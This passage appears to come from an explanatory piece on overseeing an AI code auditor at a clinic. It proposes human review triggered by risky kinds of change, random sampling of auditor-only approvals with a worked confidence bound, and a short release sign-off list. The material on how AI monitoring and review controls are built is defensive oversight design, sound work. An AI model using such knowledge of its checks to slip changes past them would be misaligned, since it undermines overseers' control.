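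A safer rule would base human review on what a change can affect. The clinic could require a human reviewer for any change that adds a web address, alters a permission check, moves money or sends patient data. An ordinary program could detect many of these changes, so the decision wouldn't depend on a model's ability to detect its own uncertainty.

The clinic could also have a specialist examine a random sample of the changes that the auditor approved alone. If a sample of 300 contained no vulnerabilities, the share of all such changes with a vulnerability would probably be below 1%, at 95% confidence. But people miss flaws too, and if the specialist finds only half of them, a clean result would support a limit of only about 2%.

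The auditor's recall matters less at the final sign-off, because the decision there is whether to accept the remaining risks. Volume is also a smaller problem, as long as the team releases software less often than it changes the code. A team that releases many times a day would need a manager to approve the release rules instead of each release.

A person at this stage can also end up approving whatever they are given without checking it. The approver needs something short enough to read, such as a list of the unresolved findings, the parts nobody tested and the risks the team proposes to accept. At the clinic, the manager might see from that list that nobody has tested two refunds at once, and could hold back the refund button until someone has.
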